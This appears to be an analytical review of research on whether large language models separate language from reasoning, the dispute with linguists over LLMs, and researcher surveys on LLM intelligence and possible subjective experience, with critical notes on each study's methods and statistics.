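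It is also unclear what the later training contributes. In the commentary *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), Lupyan observes that the public showed little interest in GPT-3 but was amazed by ChatGPT, its fine-tuned version. This fits the idea that using language well takes more than prediction. But he also says the untuned models had enormous latent knowledge of language and the world. On that reading, the model had already learned most of what it needed from prediction, and further training only got it to use that knowledge.

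### Looking for the division inside models

Because the brain handles language and reasoning separately, Mahowald and colleagues expect that models will need a similar separation to use language as people do. Engineers could build it in, or it could emerge during training. Hanna and colleagues looked for signs that it had already emerged.

They studied five models with between two and eight billion adjustable numbers each: Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen-2, Mistral and OLMo. All were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Five of the ten tasks were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented word like "trult". The other five were functional, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which box an apple was in.

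For each task, they searched for the model's "circuit", a small set of its internal connections that is enough to do the task. For instance, they ran a model on "The keys on the cabinet", which should lead to "are", and on a corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet", which should lead to "is". They then ran the original sentence again, but replaced the signals outside the proposed circuit with those from the corrupted run. If the model still preferred "are", the circuit contained what the task needed. They measured this as

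faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

and looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 0.85. The circuits were tiny. The one for verb agreement contained on average only 0.71% of a model's connections.

Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the total number of distinct connections in the pair. They also ran each circuit on the other circuits' tasks to see how much of the full model's performance it recovered. If models had something like the brain's language network, the formal circuits should resemble each other on both measures and differ from the functional ones.

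| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The formal circuits overlap hardly more with each other than with the functional ones, so there is no sign of a single language region by this measure, which is the closest to the brain-imaging studies. The formal and functional circuits might have overlapped only because the functional tasks were also written in words, so Hanna and colleagues added two tasks without language, doing sums and copying random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped slightly with the formal ones, by 0.09 on average.

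The other measure shows more of a division. Circuits did better on tasks of their own kind, and when Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks ended up together. The grouping was clearer when they repeated the analysis with individual neurons. They consider this measure valid because it accounts for how much each connection matters, which simple overlap ignores. Even so, a median of 0.11 means that a circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another, so the formal tasks share some mechanisms but are far from relying on a unified network.

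The experiment is too small to settle the matter. It had only five tasks of each kind, and none tested social reasoning, because the models were poor at it. The functional tasks had to be easy enough for a small base model, so we can conclude little from the results about the much larger systems that now prove theorems. But the results do undermine any direct inference from brains to models. The aphasia cases show that people can lose language and still reason, which is a good reason to test the two abilities separately in machines. They don't show that a machine must keep the two separate to do both well, and Mahowald and colleagues accept that a system without the brain's divisions could in theory behave the same way.

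### The dispute with linguists

Mahowald has since defended the other half of the review, the claim that LLMs have learned the form of language. In a 2025 article, he and Richard Futrell reject both the view that language models are irrelevant to the study of human language and the view that the models' success has made linguistic theory obsolete. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries, many of them critical.

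One of the most hostile responses came from Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), who call LLMs "useless for linguistics" in *Large language models are not about natural language*. They mainly argue that LLMs calculate probabilities over strings of words, whereas the human mind builds nested structures that determine what a sentence means. They add that children can build these structures from little input, with a brain that uses about 20 watts, while one AI company needed 70 megawatts to run its chips in Memphis.

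They also appeal to "impossible languages", whose rules depend on word order in ways not found in any human language. In brain-imaging experiments, a network including Broca's area, which is important for language, responded differently to such rules. By contrast, LLMs in two recent studies learned English written backwards just as well as normal English.

In their 2026 reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald call the main argument the "String Statistics Strawman". They say that training on strings does not limit a model to representing strings, just as learning from sound does not limit children to representing sound. They are right about this, and the evidence on long-distance agreement suggests that models do represent more than simple word sequences. On energy, they point out that linguists often study small models, which cost about 36 cents in electricity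 to train at home.

The evidence on impossible languages is mixed. A 2024 study that Futrell and Mahowald co-wrote found that every impossible variant it tested was harder for a model to learn than English, which conflicts with the results for backwards text. They also note that in one of the brain-imaging experiments that Bolhuis and colleagues cite, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. If so, a model's ability to learn an impossible language does not by itself make it unlike a person.

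The underlying disagreement is about what language is. Bolhuis and colleagues describe it as an internal system that generates thoughts, which a person may or may not put into words. Someone with that view would not accept a division between language and thought. The aphasia cases appear to count against this view, but its defenders could reply that a stroke destroys the means of expressing and understanding sentences while leaving the internal system intact.

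On functional competence, the 2026 reply is more optimistic than the 2024 review. Futrell and Mahowald say that large models have learned enough structure to show mastery in normal usage. They concede that there is "something off" about learning only from which words occur together, without communicative goals. They expect AI agents to change this, because an agent that has to complete a task for a user has a reason to say one thing rather than another. Only Mahowald, of the review's six authors, signed the reply, so it doesn't show whether the other five have also become more optimistic.

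## Later questionnaires on intelligence and subjective experience

In the 2022 metasurvey, NLP researchers gave their views on what a language model could ever understand, but not on whether existing models understood anything. Højer and colleagues came closer to the second question by asking researchers, between November 2024 and January 2025, whether current LLM-based systems such as ChatGPT were intelligent. They received 303 complete responses from people in NLP, machine learning, cognitive science, linguistics, neuroscience and other fields.

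The metasurvey's results covered only people with recent ACL papers, but Højer and colleagues had no such requirement, and even bachelor's students could take part. They advertised on Bluesky, LinkedIn and seven mailing lists, and inside research groups they knew. Most respondents worked or studied in academia, and most were based in north-western Europe or North America. The team also announced the survey's subject in advance. In *Survey*, an invitation to one mailing list, Heinrich asked, "What do we even mean by 'intelligence', and does it apply to ChatGPT?" People with strong opinions on that question were probably more likely to reply, and the word "even" may have appealed most to those who already thought "intelligence" was overused.

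### What researchers mean by intelligence

Højer and colleagues reduced a list of 72 published definitions of intelligence to 13 criteria, with the help of other literature. Respondents ticked the criteria relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence", and later those that current LLM-based systems lacked. Ten criteria had short definitions. Reasoning, for instance, meant logical inference, and planning meant anticipating future events and organising actions around a deliberate strategy. The team left the other three out of its main analysis because they had no definition.

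| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current LLM systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Language understanding* | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity* | 56% | 50% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Consciousness* | 35% | 63% |
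| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

*\*Respondents used their own definition. The table omits perception and interaction with the environment.*

More than 80% of respondents chose generalization, adaptability and reasoning, and the choice of criteria hardly varied with field, occupation or career stage. Højer and colleagues see this agreement as a basis for a more specific debate. But generalization and adaptability are nearly the same idea. The questionnaire defined the first as handling new types of data and situations, and the second as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks. Respondents who chose one tended to choose the other, with a correlation of 0.45, the highest for any pair.

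Another 86 people began the questionnaire without finishing it, and many left just after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues suggest that even researchers interested enough to volunteer find it hard to say what they mean by intelligence. They may be right, but people abandon online forms for many reasons. A clearer sign of difficulty is that 62% of respondents thought no existing test adequately measures intelligence. The most popular option, chosen by 37%, was tests of generalization, which use material that differs from the system's training data.

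The column on what LLMs lack covers the systems of late 2024. Respondents judged ChatGPT almost two years before a Claude model found the new method for 3-SAT, so the 59% for reasoning is weak evidence of what researchers would answer now.

### Between ants and amoebas

About 29% of respondents agreed that current LLM-based systems were intelligent, and only 3% agreed strongly, while 31% strongly disagreed. On a separate list of animals and machines, fewer respondents called LLM chatbots intelligent than ants, but more chose chatbots than amoebas. Slightly fewer chose LLM-based agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, than chatbots.

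This ranking fits poorly with the criteria respondents favoured most, because ants are not known for logical inference. Højer and colleagues mention that researchers may use "intelligence" in different senses for different kinds of entity, which could explain the mismatch. If so, some of the 71% who said no might agree that an LLM reasons better than an ant but still reserve the word for living things.

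About 40% expected future systems "based on similar technology" to be intelligent, compared with the 29% who considered current LLMs intelligent. The team addressed the question about future systems to people who thought current ones fell short, but 291 of the 303 respondents answered it, so most of those who already considered LLMs intelligent must have answered too. If all of them said yes again, only about 11 percentage points of the 40% came from sceptics. Since sceptics made up 71% of respondents, that is roughly one sceptic in six.

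About 45% of cognitive scientists and a similar share of computational social scientists called current systems intelligent, compared with 14% of computational linguists. The share was highest among human-computer interaction researchers, at 60%, but only eight of them responded.

The overall effect of field is statistically significant, but the percentages for individual fields are imprecise. Respondents chose their main field from 15 options, an average of about 20 people per field. Even if 40 cognitive scientists had answered, the margin of error around their 45% would be about 15 points either way. With 40 people in each group, chance would not easily explain the gap between cognitive scientists and computational linguists, but it could easily explain smaller differences. For example, Højer and colleagues list people who gave "AI" as their field among the most sceptical, although 73%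 of them disagreed, compared with 71% of the whole sample.

The results by career stage need more care. Højer and colleagues report that 48% of postdocs and 56% of students called current systems intelligent, compared with 23% of senior researchers. Suppose that postdocs and students together agreed at a rate of about 52%, and everyone else at the senior rate. Their share of the sample, *p*, then follows from

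0.52*p* + 0.23(1 − *p*) = 0.29, which gives *p* ≈ 0.21.

Postdocs and students would have made up only about a fifth of the sample, and less if junior faculty were more willing than senior faculty to call LLMs intelligent. That is possible but seems low for a questionnaire that circulated in university research groups. "Students" may mean only some of the students, since the form listed research students separately from bachelor's and master's students. Younger researchers were probably less sceptical, since the effect of career stage is also statistically significant, but the 56% figure does not reliably show what students in general thought.

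Only 16% of respondents said they were trying to create intelligent technology, and they were more likely than the others to consider current systems intelligent. This goal could influence how people judge LLMs, but people who already think LLMs are intelligent also have more reason to take up the goal.

### Did opinion on understanding shift after 2022?

Højer and colleagues were surprised that only 36% ticked language understanding as lacking, given how many papers argue that LLMs rely on surface patterns. They say the number indicates a change since 2022, when the metasurvey found an even split, but the two results don't show a change.

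The 2022 statement was about what some text-only model could do with enough data and computing power, while the newer item was about the systems of late 2024. Someone who thought that a future model might understand language, but that ChatGPT did not, would have agreed with the first and ticked the box in the second. By then ChatGPT could also process images, so the metasurvey's statement about multimodal models might be a slightly closer comparison. Of those who took a side on that statement, 33% rejected it, and the newer figure of 36% looks like no change from that.

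The difference in format is another problem. The metasurvey's percentages count only people who explicitly agreed or disagreed. In the later questionnaire, respondents ticked the abilities they thought LLMs lacked, and they could leave a box empty because they thought LLMs had the ability, were unsure, or were in a hurry. The results for embodiment show how much this matters, since 47% did not tick it as lacking even though the questionnaire defined it as "being situated in a physical environment", which ChatGPT plainly is not.

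The wording may explain some of this. Højer and colleagues asked which "criteria of intelligence" were lacking, and only 23% considered embodiment relevant to intelligence, so others may have left it unticked even if they thought it was missing. The same could have happened with language understanding, which 43% did not consider relevant. If everyone knew that ChatGPT had no body, only 53% of those who thought embodiment was missing ticked the box. If people who thought language understanding was missing ticked that box at the same rate, their true share would be 0.36 ÷ 0.53, or about 68%. This is not an estimate, because there is no particular reason to think the rates were equal, but it shows that the same data could fit a large majority who thought LLMs did not understand language.

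The samples also differ. Højer and colleagues surveyed NLP researchers alongside neuroscientists, psychologists and others, who may mean something different by "language understanding" than NLP researchers do. They also let each respondent define the term.

Opinion may still have shifted, since researchers had used ChatGPT for two years by then. Asking ACL authors about the 2022 statements again would test this, but nobody seems to have published a repeat by December 2026.

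### How likely researchers thought AI experience was

A questionnaire can avoid the ambiguity of a box left empty by asking for probabilities. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults for probabilities, and published the results in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They defined a system as having subjective experience if it has a point of view from which it perceives things or feels, for example, pleasure or pain. The definition covers what philosophers usually call consciousness and applies to any AI system, not only LLMs.

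The researchers had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a machine learning journal. None of these was an ACL venue, so the sample represents a different community from the metasurvey's. The invitation offered $50 and revealed only that the questionnaire was related to AI, which should have made people with strong feelings about machine consciousness less likely to dominate the sample. But only 6.2% of those who received the email took part, and those who didn't may have had different views.

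Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by each of three dates. After the team removed inconsistent answers, such as a lower probability for a later date, 265 researchers and 368 members of the public remained.

| | Researchers: median | Researchers: mean | Public: median | Public: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 12% | 5% | 16% |
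| 2034 | 25% | 34% | 30% | 36% |
| 2100 | 70% | 61% | 60% | 58% |

The researchers' median for 2024 is far below their mean because most gave tiny probabilities and a minority gave large ones. At least a quarter said 0%, half said 1% or less, and three quarters said 10% or less. Even if the bottom three quarters had given the highest answers consistent with those figures (0%, 1% and 10% respectively), they would have contributed only 2.75 points to the mean of 12.47. The top quarter's answers must therefore have averaged at least 39%.

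The median researcher thought it almost certain that no AI system had experiences in 2024, while around 65 of the 265 thought, on average, that there was a substantial chance. Reporting only the median leaves out this second group, and reporting only the mean of 12% suggests a typical view that few people may have held. For 2100, the mean is lower than the median because most researchers thought AI experience likely by then and a minority of doubters pulled the average down. A quarter put the chance at 30% or less.

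These answers give another reason not to assume that respondents to Højer and colleagues' questionnaire thought LLMs had every trait they left unticked. In that questionnaire, 37% did not tick consciousness as something LLMs lacked, but it is unlikely that so many believed ChatGPT was conscious. Six months earlier, no more than a quarter of the researchers who gave Dreksler and colleagues a probability had put the chance of any conscious AI above 10%, though the two samples differ.

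Other respondents had to name the year for a given probability instead of the probability for a given year. The researchers' median answers were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2100 for a 90% chance. That 90% is much higher than the 70% for 2100 in the table. One likely reason is that this group could not answer "never", so even people who thought AI experience impossible had to name a date. When Dreksler and colleagues separately asked everyone for the probability that AI would never have subjective experience, the median was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public.

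AI researchers and the public did not differ significantly on the timing. Either the researchers' technical knowledge makes little difference to their answers, or neither group had thought much about the question. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people who have not considered a subject before may give unstable answers. They also note that emphasising pleasure and pain in the definition may make respondents more sceptical.

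As in the metasurvey, respondents predicted their colleagues' answers. The median researcher guessed that other AI researchers would put the chance of AI experience by 2034 at 50%, twice the actual figure of 25%. Some may have just picked the middle of the scale. Among researchers who instead had to guess the year by which their colleagues would put the chance at 50%, the median guess of about 2050 was correct.

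### Ability without experience

AI researchers were less likely than the public to think that difficult work requires subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues asked which of 13 tasks an AI system would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. For working as a therapist, 43% of researchers and 68% of the public thought it was necessary. The figures were 33% and 61% for acting as a fair judge, and 25% and 31% for developing a scientific theory. There was no task for which a majority of researchers thought subjective experience was necessary.

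Progress in ability alone should therefore do little to persuade most AI researchers that a system is conscious. A researcher can think LLMs have a great deal of functional competence and still give a 1% probability that they are conscious. It is less clear what would persuade them. Their median estimate was 60% that people would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience.

About 46% of the researchers agreed that society should protect the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience for their own sake, compared with 12% for systems without it. The median researcher would need to be 65% confident that a system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration.

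### Specialists on the mind

AI researchers are experts on how the systems work, but not necessarily on consciousness. Dreksler and colleagues compare their results with a 2020 survey of philosophers, a survey of consciousness researchers published by Francken and colleagues in 2022, and forecasts that Caviola and Saad collected from 67 experts in 2025. They found that AI systems are unlikely to have subjective experience now but could have it later, and they describe this as broadly in line with all three. The comparison supports only that general finding, because the studies differ in their dates, questions and types of expert.

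These questionnaires do not establish what researchers think about beliefs or desires in LLMs. Højer and colleagues asked about neither. They used "goal achievement" to mean accomplishing defined objectives, which a chess program does without wanting to win. Dreksler and colleagues asked when AI systems would first have agency, but a respondent's answer does not show whether they think an LLM believes what it writes.

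*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) does include preferences. It combines expert judgements into a statistical estimate of whether a system is conscious, rather than polling opinion. The researchers began with 13 perspectives on consciousness. Some are scientific theories, and others are informal ideas, such as that a system is conscious if it seems like a person when you interact with it. For each perspective, they worked out which general features would count as evidence, and then which more observable indicators would suggest those features. The 206 indicators include whether the system is made of carbon-based molecules, whether it represents itself, and whether it systematically prefers certain activities.

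Experts then estimated how likely a given system was to have each indicator, except where the answer was obvious. The model starts with a prior probability of consciousness and adjusts it according to these estimates, separately for each perspective. It then averages the results, giving more weight to the perspectives that experts in philosophy of mind and cognitive science found more plausible. Those weights came from a pilot study for which the team contacted about 30 people.

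Shiller and colleagues found that the evidence was against consciousness in the LLMs of 2024, but not decisively. It was much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in Eliza, and from some perspectives it favoured LLM consciousness. The results from their model strongly favoured consciousness in chickens. They urge particular caution about the exact probabilities, and some of the inputs are open to the same disputes as the questionnaires. They acknowledge that whether an LLM "prefers" one activity to another depends partly on what an expert thinks a genuine preference requires.
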